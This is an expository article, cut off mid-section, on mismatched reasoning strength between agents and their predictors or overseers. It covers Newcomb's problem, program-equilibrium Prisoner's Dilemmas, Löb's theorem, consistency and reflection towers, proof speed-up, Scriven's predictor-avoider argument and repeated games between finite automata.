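# Mismatched reasoning strength between an agent and whoever predicts it

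## What makes one reasoner stronger than another

Reasoning strength is mismatched when an agent can work out more, or less, than the party that tries to anticipate or judge it. This comes up in game theory, decision theory and the oversight of AI systems. Everyday examples include a chess engine playing a beginner and a reviewer who has to approve code by a better programmer. The stronger side often benefits from its extra strength, but sometimes that strength is useless or even harmful to it.

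In the 1960s, philosophers debated a version of the problem, whether anyone can predict a person who is able to copy the prediction. Game theorists studied it in the 1980s for players of unequal complexity. In the 2010s, logicians and decision theorists studied agents that search for proofs about one another. Since 2022, researchers have run experiments in which weaker language models judge or train stronger ones.

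"Stronger" means two different things in this literature. A reasoner can have stronger axioms, meaning its formal system proves more when proof length is unlimited. Or it can have more computation, meaning more steps, more memory, or room for longer proofs. For example, a supercomputer deriving the consequences of a few weak axioms has more computation than a mathematician working with a pencil in a powerful set theory, but the mathematician has stronger axioms.

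### Predictor, opponent, overseer

The other party can be a predictor, who forecasts the agent's choice; an opponent, who plays a game against the agent; or an overseer, who judges the agent's work and decides whether to approve it. Most of the examples of predictors and opponents come from two small games.

The standard setting for a predictor is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). Before the agent chooses, a predictor with an excellent record forecasts the choice. It puts the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecasts one-boxing and leaves that box empty if it forecasts two-boxing. The agent knows all of this, and its choice cannot change what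 is in the boxes.

The argument for two-boxing is that taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking one, whatever the opaque box holds. The argument for one-boxing starts from the predictor's record. If the forecast is right with probability *p* whichever way the agent chooses, one-boxers receive $1,000,000 × *p* on average and two-boxers receive $1,000,000 × (1 − *p*) + $1,000. One-boxers therefore average more whenever *p* exceeds 0.5005, which is barely better than chance. At *p* = 0.99, one-boxers average $990,000 and two-boxers average $11,000.

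The rules don't specify how the predictor predicts the agent, and the strength it needs relative to the agent depends on its method. A predictor that runs a copy of the agent needs at least as much computation as the agent uses. If it instead looks for proofs about the agent, it needs axioms that allow those proofs.

For opponents the usual setting is the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose, once and without seeing the other's move, to cooperate (C) or defect (D). Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, uses these payoffs, with the first player's number first:

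| | Second player: C | Second player: D |
|---|---|---|
| First player: C | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| First player: D | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player who switches from cooperating (C) to defecting (D) raises their own payoff by 1 and lowers the other player's by 2. Defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone. Both players would still prefer mutual cooperation, which gives them 2 each, to mutual defection, which gives them 1 each.

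In the 1960s the game theorist Anatol Rapoport argued that two rational players who know each other to be rational should cooperate. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, quote a later statement of the argument, which says that the players are alike and in the same position, so they will make the same decision, just as two good students get the same answer to the same sum. The argument depends on this likeness, so it doesn't apply when one player reasons better than the other. In the 1980s the game theorist Ken Binmore criticized theories that assume players reason alike, and held that a rational player must also cope with opponents who reason differently. He proposed modeling the players as computer programs that exchange their code before play. Barasz and colleagues point out that this version of the game is close to Newcomb's problem,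 since each player also predicts the other.

### Formal systems and the provability box

Comparing reasoners by their axioms requires an exact notion of what follows from what. A formal system is a set of axioms together with rules of inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* adds the requirement that a mechanical procedure can decide whether a formula is an axiom and whether a step follows the rules. A proof is a finite sequence of formulas in which each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines. A machine can therefore check any proof, however hard it was to find. The notation T ⊢ A means that the system T has a proof of A.

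The usual example is Peano Arithmetic (PA). It has a few axioms for zero, the next number, addition and multiplication. It also has induction, which means that if zero has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every natural number has it.

A system is consistent if it proves no contradiction, and sound if everything it proves is true. Every sound system is consistent, but a consistent system can be unsound. For example, if PA is consistent, then adding the axiom "PA is inconsistent" produces a system that is still consistent (this follows from Gödel's theorem below) but unsound, because the new axiom is false.

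PA can express facts about proofs as well as numbers, because every formula and every proof can be given a code number. "The number *x* codes a proof of the formula with code *y*" is then a statement of arithmetic, and so is "some number codes a proof of A". Logicians write the second statement as □A and read it "A is provable". If ⊥ is a fixed contradiction such as 0 = 1, then □⊥ means that the system proves a contradiction, and ¬□⊥ means that the system is consistent. □ₖA means that A has a proof of at most *k* symbols. Critch counts symbols rather than lines because even a three-line proof can contain a line too long for any computer to store.

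The theorems below need only three facts about the box. The textbook chapter *The Unprovability of Consistency* lists them as follows:

- **P1.** If T ⊢ A, then T ⊢ □A. When a proof exists, T can verify it by arithmetic.
- **P2.** T ⊢ □(A → B) → (□A → □B). A proof of "if A then B" and a proof of A, placed end to end, make a proof of B.
- **P3.** T ⊢ □A → □□A. This is P1 carried out inside T.

P1 and P2 are quick to show for PA. P3 takes about a dozen pages of coding.

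### Gödel's second theorem and Löb's theorem

Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, from 1931, states that no consistent formal system T with enough arithmetic proves its own consistency, written ¬□⊥.

The theorem limits only what a system can prove from its own axioms, so the system's consistency may still be provable by other means. Gerhard Gentzen proved PA consistent in 1936, using a form of induction that goes beyond PA's. But the theorem does rule out a consistency proof in a weaker system contained in the original one. If set theory cannot prove that set theory is consistent, then neither can PA, because set theory proves everything that PA proves.

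Löb's theorem is the more general result. It grew out of a question that Leon Henkin asked in 1952. Gödel had studied a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability; what about a sentence equivalent to its own provability? Martin Löb answered in 1955 with a theorem about statements of the form □A → A, "if A is provable, then A". One would think these come for free, at least in a sound system. Löb showed that they don't:

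> If T ⊢ □A → A, then T ⊢ A.

A system proves "if A is provable, then A" only when it proves A. Henkin's sentence H is constructed so that the system proves "if H is provable, then H", so the system also proves H.

The proof also uses the diagonal lemma. For any property that T can express, the lemma gives a sentence S for which T proves "S holds if and only if S has the property". The proof applies the lemma to the property "if this sentence is provable, then A". Each of the following lines is a theorem of T.

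1. S ↔ (□S → A). The diagonal lemma supplies S.
2. S → (□S → A). This is the left-to-right half of line 1.
3. □(S → (□S → A)). Line 2 has a proof, so by P1 the system also proves that it has one.
4. □S → □(□S → A). By P2, a proof of S would combine with the proof of line 2 into a proof of "if S is provable, then A".
5. □S → (□□S → □A). P2 again: add a proof that S is provable, and the result is a proof of A.
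6. □S → □□S. This is P3. If S is provable, then it is provable that S is provable.
7. □S → □A. Line 6 delivers the extra ingredient that line 5 asked for.
8. □A → A. This is the assumption of the theorem.
9. □S → A. Chain lines 7 and 8.
10. S. Line 9 is the right-hand side of line 1, so the left-hand side follows.
11. □S. Line 10 has a proof, so P1 applies.
12. A. Lines 9 and 11 give it.

Lines 1 to 7 hold for any A. The proof doesn't use the assumption until line 8, and from there it reaches A in four short steps. *The Unprovability of Consistency* compares the argument with Curry's paradox, in which the sentence "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists" seems to prove that Santa Claus exists. Replacing "true" with "provable" turns the paradox into a theorem.

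Gödel's result follows from Löb's theorem when A is ⊥, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* notes. The formula □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥. If T proves it, then by Löb's theorem T also proves ⊥, so T is inconsistent.

A reasoner that works inside T therefore cannot prove in general that whatever T proves is true. It can prove this for each sentence it has already proved, but there the assurance adds nothing. An agent that wants to rely on the future conclusions of a successor with the same axioms has the same problem, which LessWrong's *tiling agents* calls the Löbian obstacle.

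### Two towers above Peano Arithmetic

Gödel's theorem also shows how to build a stronger system by adding, as an axiom, a statement the old system could not prove about itself. Two kinds of statement are natural to add, and adding either kind repeatedly produces a tower of increasingly strong systems.

First, a reasoner can be stronger than another because it assumes the weaker one's system is consistent. Barasz and colleagues define PA+0 as PA, and PA+(n+1) as PA+n together with the axiom that PA+n is consistent. If □ means "provable in PA", PA+1 adds ¬□⊥ and PA+2 adds ¬□□⊥. The second box appears because a contradiction in PA+1 amounts to a PA proof of □⊥. *Slow and Ordinary Provability for Peano Arithmetic* (2016) notes that each theory is strictly stronger than the one before it. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA+n does not prove its own consistency, but PA+(n+1) proves it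 in one line.

The second thing to add is the assumption that the theory is sound. For a theory T, let T[0] be T, and let T[1] be T plus every sentence of the form □φ → φ, where the box stands for provability in T. T[2] adds to T[1] every sentence of the same form, with the box now standing for provability in T[1], and so on. Logicians call such sentences reflection principles.

A soundness step is much bigger than a consistency step, because one step up the soundness tower covers every finite level of the consistency tower. PA[1] contains □⊥ → ⊥, which is PA's consistency, so it covers PA+1. It also contains □□⊥ → □⊥. Together, these imply □□⊥ → ⊥, or ¬□□⊥, which is the new axiom of PA+2. The next reflection sentence yields the axiom of PA+3 in the same way, and so on for each finite level.

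Authors use "PA+1" for both constructions, which often causes confusion. Barasz and colleagues mean PA plus the consistency of PA, while other writers on the same problems mean PA plus all the reflection sentences, which is PA[1]. Below, PA+n always refers to a level of the consistency tower.

Neither tower conflicts with Löb's theorem, because the new axioms at each level are about the level below. PA[1] contains "if PA proves φ, then φ" but not "if PA[1] proves φ, then φ". By Löb's theorem, a system that proved every such sentence about its own proofs would prove every φ, including 0 = 1.

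Both towers continue past the finite floors, along the ordinals, the numbers mathematicians use to count beyond infinity. For the consistency tower, *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) takes the union of all floors below at a limit such as ω, the first infinite ordinal, and then continues adding consistency axioms. Stating that the theory at floor ω is consistent requires describing its infinitely many axioms in the language of arithmetic. There are many ways to do this, and the choice greatly affects what the tower can prove. Alan Turing showed that, with suitable descriptions, a consistency tower proves every true statement of the form "no number has this checkable property". Solomon Feferman proved a stronger result in 1962. According to *Feferman's completeness theorem* (2024), a tower built on a stronger form of reflection proves every truth of arithmetic, and the height needed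 is at most ω^ω^(ω+1).

Turing's and Feferman's proofs do not give a reasoner a way to become omniscient, because both rely on non-standard descriptions of the axioms. To reach a particular truth, the reasoner must first pick the right description. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* states that Turing's completeness theorem "as usual is of no value".

### What axioms buy and what computation buys

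Stronger axioms are unnecessary for one large class of questions, those that a program can decide. Suppose a program halts after a million steps and outputs D. Each step changes the machine's memory according to a fixed rule, and very weak arithmetic can prove what each change produces. Together, these million small proofs show that the program outputs D. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even Robinson arithmetic, which is roughly PA without induction, settles every case of every such question. No stronger system, up to and including set theory, settles every case of any other question.

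A predictor with weak axioms and unlimited time can thus forecast any agent whose program halts, so long as the agent's run doesn't depend on the forecast. It needs the time because a proof that writes out the run is at least as long as the run.

Some true general statements, however, can't be proved in PA. One example concerns Goodstein sequences. A Goodstein sequence can start from any whole number, written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written the same way. The next term comes from replacing every 2 with a 3 and subtracting 1, the one after that from replacing every 3 with a 4 and subtracting 1, and so on. From 3 the sequence runs 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. From 4 it runs 4, 26, 41, 60 and keeps climbing for an extremely long time. Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every such sequence eventually reaches 0, and Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA does not prove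 this.

Peano arithmetic (PA) can prove Goodstein's theorem for any particular starting number by writing out the sequence until it reaches zero. For 3 this takes a few lines. For 4 the number of steps has more than 121 million digits, so the written-out sequence would not fit in the universe. A stronger system can prove the general theorem once and get the case of 4 by substitution. Its axioms let it prove a theorem that PA can't, and also give it much shorter proofs of some cases than PA's most obvious method does.

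In 1936 Gödel stated a theorem about how much a stronger system can shorten proofs. Let Z₀ be PA, let Z₁ be second-order arithmetic, which can also speak of sets of numbers, let Z₂ be the next order up, and so on. *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs* (Buss 2021) gives a form of this speed-up theorem that applies to each system and the next. For any computable function *f*, however fast it grows, some theorem of each system has a proof of *n* steps in the next system but needs more than *f*(*n*) steps in its own.

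Gödel never published a proof of the theorem. Andrzej Mostowski in 1952, and Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski in 1971, proved it for length in symbols. The proof for length in steps, Gödel's own measure, came later, and Buss credits a stronger version of that result to Gödel's paper and his own 1994 paper. In this version, the weaker system can prove every statement in some family, but no fixed number of steps is enough for all of them, whereas some fixed number is enough in the stronger system.

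Going up one level of the consistency tower is enough for speed-up, without adding a whole order of arithmetic. Let Con(*n*) be the statement that no PA proof of at most *n* symbols ends in a contradiction. PA proves Con(*n*) for every particular *n*, but Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that these proofs need at least *n*^ε symbols for some fixed ε above zero. Pudlák later raised the bound to nearly proportional to *n*, under a suitable formalization. PA+1 has the axiom that no PA proof of any length ends in a contradiction, so it can prove Con(*n*) in a few lines plus the space needed to write *n*. When *n* is 10^100, writing it takes 333 binary digits, while PA's shortest proof of Con(*n*) is too long for any physical computer to produce.

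Finding a proof also takes computation, even when the proof is short. In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, Gödel asked how many steps a machine needs to decide whether a formula has a proof of *n* symbols. If the number grew only like *n* or *n*², he wrote, a machine could take over the mathematician's work on yes-or-no questions, apart from the choice of axioms. Such a fast method would settle the P versus NP problem, which asks whether every puzzle with quickly checkable solutions is also quick to solve. Buss argues from experience that no such method exists, since mathematical discovery is hard for both people and machines, but nobody has proved that there isn't one.

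An overseer who shares the agent's axioms but has less computation can check a proof he could never have found, and then accept its conclusion. An overseer with weaker axioms can also check that every line obeys the agent's rules, but this only establishes that the agent's system proves φ. To conclude φ itself, he needs a reflection principle for the agent's system, which is stronger than his own.

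### A program that always defects

The smallest example of a gap in axioms comes from the Prisoner's Dilemma with exchanged source code. One program in this game, which Barasz and colleagues call DefectBot, ignores its opponent's code and returns D. Here *c* stands for the statement "DefectBot cooperates".

PA proves ¬*c* because DefectBot's run is one step long, so a proof can include all of it. A predictor that works in PA can therefore predict DefectBot itself.

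If PA is consistent, it cannot prove ¬□*c*, the statement that PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates, even though it proves ¬*c*. A system that proves ¬*c* fails to prove *c* only if it is consistent. Since PA proves ¬*c*, it also proves □¬*c* by P1. Together with □*c*, this would give □⊥ by P2, so PA proves □*c* → □⊥. It also proves □⊥ → □*c*, because everything follows from a contradiction. The statements ¬□*c* and ¬□⊥ are therefore equivalent in PA, and a PA proof of ¬□*c* would give a PA proof of PA's consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, no such proof exists unless PA is inconsistent. PA+1 has ¬□⊥ as an axiom, so it proves ¬□*c* immediately.

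With a limit on proof length, the difference in axioms becomes a difference in computation. For each *k*, PA does prove ¬□ₖ*c*, since only finitely many strings have *k* symbols or fewer and a long enough proof can check them all. These proofs grow with *k* as the proofs of Con(*n*) grow with *n*, while a proof in PA+1 needs only a few lines and the digits of *k*.

This affects forecasts of agents that act on proofs, but not forecasts of DefectBot. For example, one such agent cooperates exactly when PA proves that its opponent will cooperate with it. It defects against DefectBot because no such proof exists. A predictor with the axioms of PA+1 can prove that the agent will defect, but one with only the axioms of PA cannot, however long it searches.

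## 1963–1966: predicting someone who can copy the prediction

If a predictor can run a copy of an agent, the agent may also be able to run a copy of the predictor. In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965), the philosopher Michael Scriven used this possibility to argue that some human choices cannot be predicted, no matter how much the predictor knows or how well they reason.

### Scriven's argument

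Scriven started from forecasts that defeat themselves once people learn of them. For example, an insurance agent turns down a driver with a bad record. The driver realizes that the agent expects another accident, so he drives more carefully and proves the agent wrong. Such cases don't threaten prediction in general, because the agent could have kept his opinion to himself, so Scriven wanted a case where secrecy doesn't help.

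Scriven imagined someone who wants, above all, to do something other than what the predictor expects. David Lewis and Jane Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), call this person the avoider. She could choose at random among *n* options, which would leave the predictor a 1 in *n* chance of being right, but that would make her only as unpredictable as a roulette wheel or a quantum event. Scriven's stronger strategy is for her to repeat the predictor's calculation, find out what he predicts and do something else.

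The argument has three conditions:

1. The avoider chooses rationally between two or more options and is able to take any of them.
2. Surprising the predictor is worth more to her than any difference in value between the options.
3. She knows what information the predictor is using, and can work out anything it implies about her choice before she has to choose.

Suppose the predictor's information implies that the avoider will take option A, and that this is true. The predictor is rational, so he predicts A. The avoider works this out (condition 3) and takes something else (condition 2). The prediction is then false, which contradicts the assumption. Scriven wrote that "Secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not," and concluded that the information implies either a false prediction or none at all.

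He concluded from this that psychologists could never learn enough to predict everything that other psychologists do. He thought determinism might still be true, in the sense that exact laws explain every choice afterwards, but it would not make every choice predictable beforehand.

Patrick Suppes responded to Scriven's paper before it was in print. He read his comments at a meeting of the American Philosophical Association in Columbus, Ohio, on May 2, 1963, and published them as *On an Example of Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1964).

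### Why reversing the prediction does not help

Many people first respond that the predictor should work out a prediction and then reverse it. If his calculation gives "left", he knows the avoider will do the opposite, so he predicts "right".

Lewis and Richardson reject this response, although they also reject Scriven's conclusion. The reversal is one more step in the predictor's calculation, and the avoider copies the whole calculation, so she also arrives at "right" and goes left. A second reversal fails the same way, as does any rule for deciding when to stop reversing. However he calculates, the predictor has to end with a final prediction, and she does the opposite of it.

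A third person who watches both the predictor and the avoider may do better. If he knows that the predictor will say "right" and that the avoider will do the opposite, he can predict "left". Scriven replied that this works only if the avoider isn't also trying to defeat the third person, or doesn't know what the third person knows. But Scriven conceded that an avoider with *n* options can defeat at most *n* − 1 predictors. If there are only two options and two predictors disagree, one of them has to be right.

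### The Compatibility Premise

Lewis and Richardson argue that if the predictor lacks data or makes mistakes, his failure only shows that he wasn't good enough to predict this avoider. For his failure to matter, he must have perfect knowledge of the data and laws, be perfectly reliable, and be able to do enough calculation to finish the prediction. The avoider must meet the same requirements, or she may fail to copy his prediction. Scriven stated the requirements for the avoider but not those for the predictor, so he never asked whether both could meet them at once.

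The predictor and the avoider can both have perfect knowledge and perfect reliability. It is harder for both to do enough calculation, because each must work through the other's calculation, so the amount each needs depends on how much the other does. Scriven's argument requires some pair of amounts that would let both finish. Lewis and Richardson call this hidden assumption the Compatibility Premise, and they find no reason to accept it.

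They illustrate it with two diagrams in which height shows the amount of calculation available to the predictor, and distance to the right shows the amount available to the avoider. Each diagram marks the area where the predictor finishes and the area where the avoider finishes. In the first diagram, where the premise is true, these areas overlap in the upper right, so both finish there. In the second, where the premise is false, the areas don't overlap, so at least one of the two always fails to finish. They compare this to an arms race, in which each country's need for weapons depends on what the other has, and there may be no pair of levels that satisfies both.

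Scriven's argument fails if the predictor and the avoider can't both finish their calculations. If only the predictor finishes, the avoider never learns the prediction, so it comes true. If the predictor doesn't finish, he has to guess. The avoider may still be able to calculate enough to copy his guess and defy it; otherwise she has to guess too. If his guess turns out wrong, more calculation could have prevented the error.

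The Compatibility Premise is easy to miss because the sentence "Both can do enough calculation to finish" is ambiguous. It may mean that the predictor could do enough against any given avoider, and that the avoider could do enough against any given predictor. Lewis and Richardson accept both of these statements. But the sentence may also mean that the two could do enough against each other at the same time, which is the premise.

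So for every predictor there is some avoider who escapes him. Scriven wanted the stronger claim that some avoider escapes every predictor, but that doesn't follow, just as "everyone has a mother" doesn't imply that someone is the mother of everyone.

Scriven's comparison with Gödel's theorem supports the weaker claim. He pointed out that Gödel showed each system leaves some formula unproved, which a stronger system may prove, rather than finding one formula that no system can prove. Similarly, a choice that one predictor can't forecast may be easy for a predictor that can calculate more.

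### An example with step budgets

Suppose the predictor and the avoider are programs with copies of each other's code, and the avoider must turn left or right. Simulating one step of the other program takes ten steps, while turning or issuing a prediction takes one.

The avoider simulates the predictor for up to *s* steps. If the simulation produces a prediction, the avoider turns the other way. Otherwise, it turns left. The predictor simulates the avoider for up to *t* steps. If the simulated avoider turns, the predictor predicts that turn. Otherwise, it guesses by a fixed rule.

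An avoider that sees no prediction turns at its step 10*s* + 1. The predictor therefore finishes, meaning that it sees the turn, only if *t* is at least 10*s* + 1. A predictor that sees no turn guesses at its step 10*t* + 1, so the avoider sees the guess only if *s* is at least 10*t* + 1. With *s* = 100, the results are:

| Steps *t* that the predictor simulates | Who finishes | Result |
|---|---|---|
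| 0 to 9 | The avoider | It sees the guess and turns the other way |
| 10 to 1,000 | Neither | The avoider turns left, and the guess may or may not match |
| 1,001 or more | The predictor | It correctly predicts "left" |

No choice of *s* and *t* lets both programs finish, because each has to run longer than the other, the predictor to detect the turn and the avoider to obtain the prediction. The Compatibility Premise is therefore false for these programs.

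Either side can still overtake the other with a bigger budget. The predictor with *t* = 1,001 beats the avoider with *s* = 100, but loses to one with *s* = 10,011. A predictor with *t* = 100,111 beats that avoider.

The advantage here comes from computation, not axioms. The two codes determine which way the avoider turns, and even weak axioms are enough to prove it. This is also a problem for Scriven's proof, which concludes that the information implies either nothing or something false. In the first row, the information implies the right answer, but the predictor stops too early to find it.

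A predictor can also read the avoider's code instead of simulating it, and learn that the avoider stops simulating the predictor after 100 steps and turns left. The predictor can then wait until those 100 steps have passed and predict "left", which is correct and takes far less work than simulating 1,001 steps. This enlarges the area in which the predictor wins, but the two areas still don't overlap. An avoider that simulated a little further would reach the prediction and turn right.

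### The avoider without a limit

Scriven could drop the fixed budgets and suppose that the avoider calculates for as long as she needs, delaying her choice until she has either copied the prediction or found that the predictor can't finish. Lewis and Richardson agree that no predictor with a finite amount of calculation could beat her, because she can always make him need more than he has.

Lewis and Richardson object that an avoider capable of unlimited calculation is impossible, although they allow her any finite limit. If the avoider can be unlimited, so can the predictor, and then neither stops before finishing. If one finished, the other could eventually finish too, and the Compatibility Premise would be true. So if the premise is false, both must calculate forever, which Lewis and Richardson deny is possible even in principle. Scriven also gave the avoider a deadline, so under his description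 she can do unlimited calculation only if her speed is unlimited.

In the step-budget example, if neither program has a step limit, each simulates the other forever. The avoider never turns left or right, so it makes no choice that the predictor could get wrong.

### Predictions that the agent can learn

The philosophers Rummens and Cuypers returned to the problem in 2010, under the name "the paradox of predictability". Takács, in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, gives an account of their analysis. They imagine a deterministic universe and grant the predictor all the knowledge and computation it could want. It has to write down 0 or 1 at one time, and another system picks 0 or 1 at a later time. The paradox needs three conditions:

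- The predictor is part of the same universe as the system.
- The system learns the prediction before it acts.
- The system does the opposite of any prediction it learns.

If the prediction is *P*, the action is 1 − *P*. A correct prediction would need *P* = 1 − *P*, which neither 0 nor 1 satisfies.

A system needs hardly any computation to defeat a prediction that is revealed to it. In Takács's example, adapted from the philosopher Richard Holton, a superintelligent predictor has to press a red or a blue button at 11:59 to show which bulb will light at noon. A simple circuit detects the button and lights the other bulb. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, contrasts this with Scriven's version, where the avoider has to copy the prediction and the result depends on who calculates faster. No amount of speed or computing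 power helps a predictor that has to reveal its prediction. If it tries to allow for its own announcement, it has to predict what it will predict, then revise that prediction, and it never settles on an answer.

The predictor regains its advantage if it hides the prediction until the agent has acted. Someone with full knowledge can write down how Jacob will vote and mail it to him so that he reads it after the election. The opaque box in Newcomb's problem hides the prediction in the same way. Rummens and Cuypers also consider an observer outside the universe, whose prediction can't affect anything inside it. That observer can correctly predict what the inside predictor will write and that the system will do the opposite. They conclude that the action is not inherently unpredictable.

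In *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, Dorst accepts the distinction between inside and outside but thinks it leaves something unexplained. Logic rules out feeding a correct prediction to a working device of this kind, but Dorst wants to know what stops a fully informed predictor from existing alongside one. Ismael proposes a limit on information. However many past events a predictor inside the universe has recorded, it can't establish that it has recorded all the ones that matter, so it never knows the universe's complete state. This would rule out a perfect predictor of everything, but it doesn't settle which of the two programs above wins, since each has all the information it needs.

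### The halting problem and self-prediction

Victor Gijsbers objected in 2023 that even a predictor outside the universe can be defied. As Takács reports his argument, the outside observer also uses some procedure to derive its prediction from the initial state and the laws, and an avoider that can carry out the same procedure can defy the result. Gijsbers links this to Alan Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Dorst summarizes the proof by saying that, given any program that is supposed to do this, one can build a second program that uses the first to predict whether the second will stop, and then does the opposite.

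According to Takács, Rummens replied in 2024 that this is an artificial mathematical construction with no bearing on physical agents. Takács disagrees, arguing that the paradox arises because people cannot predict themselves. Suppose Peter has a computer that works out his next decision from the state of his brain and shows him the result. Reading it changes his brain, so the prediction may no longer hold. Takács concludes that Peter can never predict his own decisions, but the argument only shows that such a prediction can fail. If Peter reads that he will order paella and still wants paella, he will order it and the prediction will be correct.

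Gijsbers is right that the outcome depends on whether the avoider can copy the procedure, not on where the predictor is. But Turing's proof builds a new program for each proposed predictor rather than one avoider that escapes them all, so it supports the same weaker claim that Lewis and Richardson accepted. The proof also sets no limit on running time. An avoider with a step limit always stops, so an observer can learn what it does by running it to the end without revealing the result. To copy that observer, the avoider would have to simulate its own entire run before the run ended.

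## 1985–1994: repeated games between players of unequal complexity

Scriven's predictor and avoider are playing a version of matching pennies. In this game, two players simultaneously show heads or tails. The matcher wins 1 from the other player if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. The step-budget example was a single round of this game, which a predictor with a large enough budget was certain to win. In the 1980s, game theorists studied players who repeat a game many times and may pick their strategies at random. They found that in matching pennies a strategy has to be vastly more complex than the opponent's before the extra complexity helps, and that in some other games the simpler player can do better than the more complex one.

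### Counting the states of a strategy

In the early 1950s, engineers played tic-tac-toe on SEAC, one of the first computers. The mathematician Alan Hoffman wondered what game theorists would say about a fair game that becomes unfair because each player is limited by a program. He told the game theorist Abraham Neyman about this in 1983, as Neyman recounts in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*. Limiting strategies also seemed reasonable because a player in a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma has so many of them that their number, written out, would have more digits than there are letters in all the world's books.

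Robert Aumann had suggested in 1981 using finite automata to distinguish simple strategies from complicated ones. A finite automaton has a fixed number of states and starts in one of them. Each state prescribes a move, and the opponent's move then determines the next state. The complexity of a strategy is the number of states in the smallest automaton that plays it. For example, the "grim" strategy in the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates until the opponent defects and then defects forever, so it needs two states, one for cooperating and one for defecting.

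Neyman shows that the smallest automaton that plays a given strategy has exactly one state for each different way the strategy can continue after some history. The number of states therefore measures how much a player must remember about the past. This is computational strength, specifically memory, and does not depend on axioms.

Neyman and Ariel Rubinstein, working independently, were the first to study players modeled as automata. Neyman's *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985) deals with a game whose length both players know. Players of unlimited complexity defect in every round, because they have no reason to cooperate in the last round, so cooperating in the round before earns no reward, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. Neyman proved that near-complete cooperation becomes an equilibrium if the automata are limited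 in size, even if the limit is far larger than the number of rounds.

Rubinstein's *Modeling Bounded Rationality* (1998) explains how a limit on an automaton's states can sustain cooperation. The players begin by sending each other random messages, coded as sequences of moves, and each must repeat the other's message or face defection for the rest of the game. An automaton that can handle every message has no states left for counting to the last round. Neyman's later *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* shows that cooperation survives even if only one of the two automata has a limit that grows more slowly than exponentially with the length of the game, so a limited player can cooperate with an unlimited one even where two unlimited players could not cooperate.

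Rubinstein (1986), in *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, let the players choose the size of their automata. Each player wants the highest average payoff and, among the automata that earn it, prefers the one with the fewest states. Two grim automata are then no longer in equilibrium. Neither reaches its defecting state when they play each other, so each player would delete that state, which would remove the threat to defect.

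In his 1998 book, Rubinstein shows that the two automata in an equilibrium of this kind always have the same number of states. A player who knows the opponent's *n*-state automaton can track it with *n* states of their own and attach the best reply to each, so any more would be wasted. Extra states can be useful only to a player who doesn't know which automaton the opponent has chosen.

### Identifying the opponent

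Neyman asked his student Elchanan Ben-Porath how much larger an automaton has to be to profit from its size. *Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Ben-Porath 1991) gives two theorems in answer, first circulated in 1986. The players choose their automata at the same time, possibly at random, and the automata then play forever. Each player's payoff is the long-run average per round.

In what follows, the smaller player is the matcher in matching pennies. In a single round, the matcher can guarantee an average of 0 by tossing a fair coin. If the matcher has to choose a definite move and the opponent foresees it, the matcher gets −1. This is the matcher's security level in pure strategies, the most it can guarantee with a fixed, foreseeable move.

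Ben-Porath's first theorem says that a sufficiently large automaton holds the smaller player to the pure-strategy level. The larger player builds it as follows:

1. List every automaton with *n* states. In matching pennies there are 2^*n* ways to assign moves to the states and *n*^(2*n*) ways to assign the next states.
2. For the first automaton on the list, build a block of *n* states that tracks it and always shows the opposite coin.
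3. Start in that block. As long as the opponent's moves fit the first automaton, the larger player wins every round.
4. When a move doesn't fit, go to a block that tracks another automaton on the list, one that fits every move so far, from the state it would now be in.

Each surprise rules out at least one candidate, so the surprises eventually stop. The larger player may never learn which automaton the opponent has, but some candidate predicts all the opponent's later moves, which is enough to win. The construction needs at most *n* states for each automaton on the list. Against an opponent with 10 states, this upper bound is about 10^24 states in total.

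Neyman found a method that needs far fewer states because it replaces the list with guesses. The larger player guesses the opponent's next *n* moves at random and plays to beat them, starting over with a new guess after any mistake. If all *n* guesses are right, the opponent's automaton has been in *n* + 1 states, counting the one it started from. It has only *n* different states, so it must have returned to one of them. The larger player then guesses when the automaton was last in its present state and repeats its own moves from that point. If this guess is also right, the automaton is in the same state and meets the same moves as before, so it repeats itself and loses every round from then on.

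In matching pennies, each attempt succeeds with probability at least 1 in *n* × 2^*n*, which is 1 in 10,240 for a 10-state opponent. An automaton with room for 51,200 attempts fails less than 1% of the time. At 10 states per attempt, it has 512,000 states. This is far fewer than 10^24, but the number still grows exponentially with *n*.

### Why a polynomial advantage is not enough

In a second theorem, Ben-Porath proved that the larger player gains nothing in the limit if its automaton is only polynomially larger, such as *n*² or *n*^10 states to the smaller player's *n*. As *n* grows, the matcher's average payoff approaches 0, the same as between equal players.

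The matcher protects itself by tossing a coin *n* times before the game. It then builds an *n*-state automaton that shows these results in order, over and over, whatever the opponent does. An opponent with unlimited memory could record the sequence once and win every later round, but an opponent with *Q* states cannot store it.

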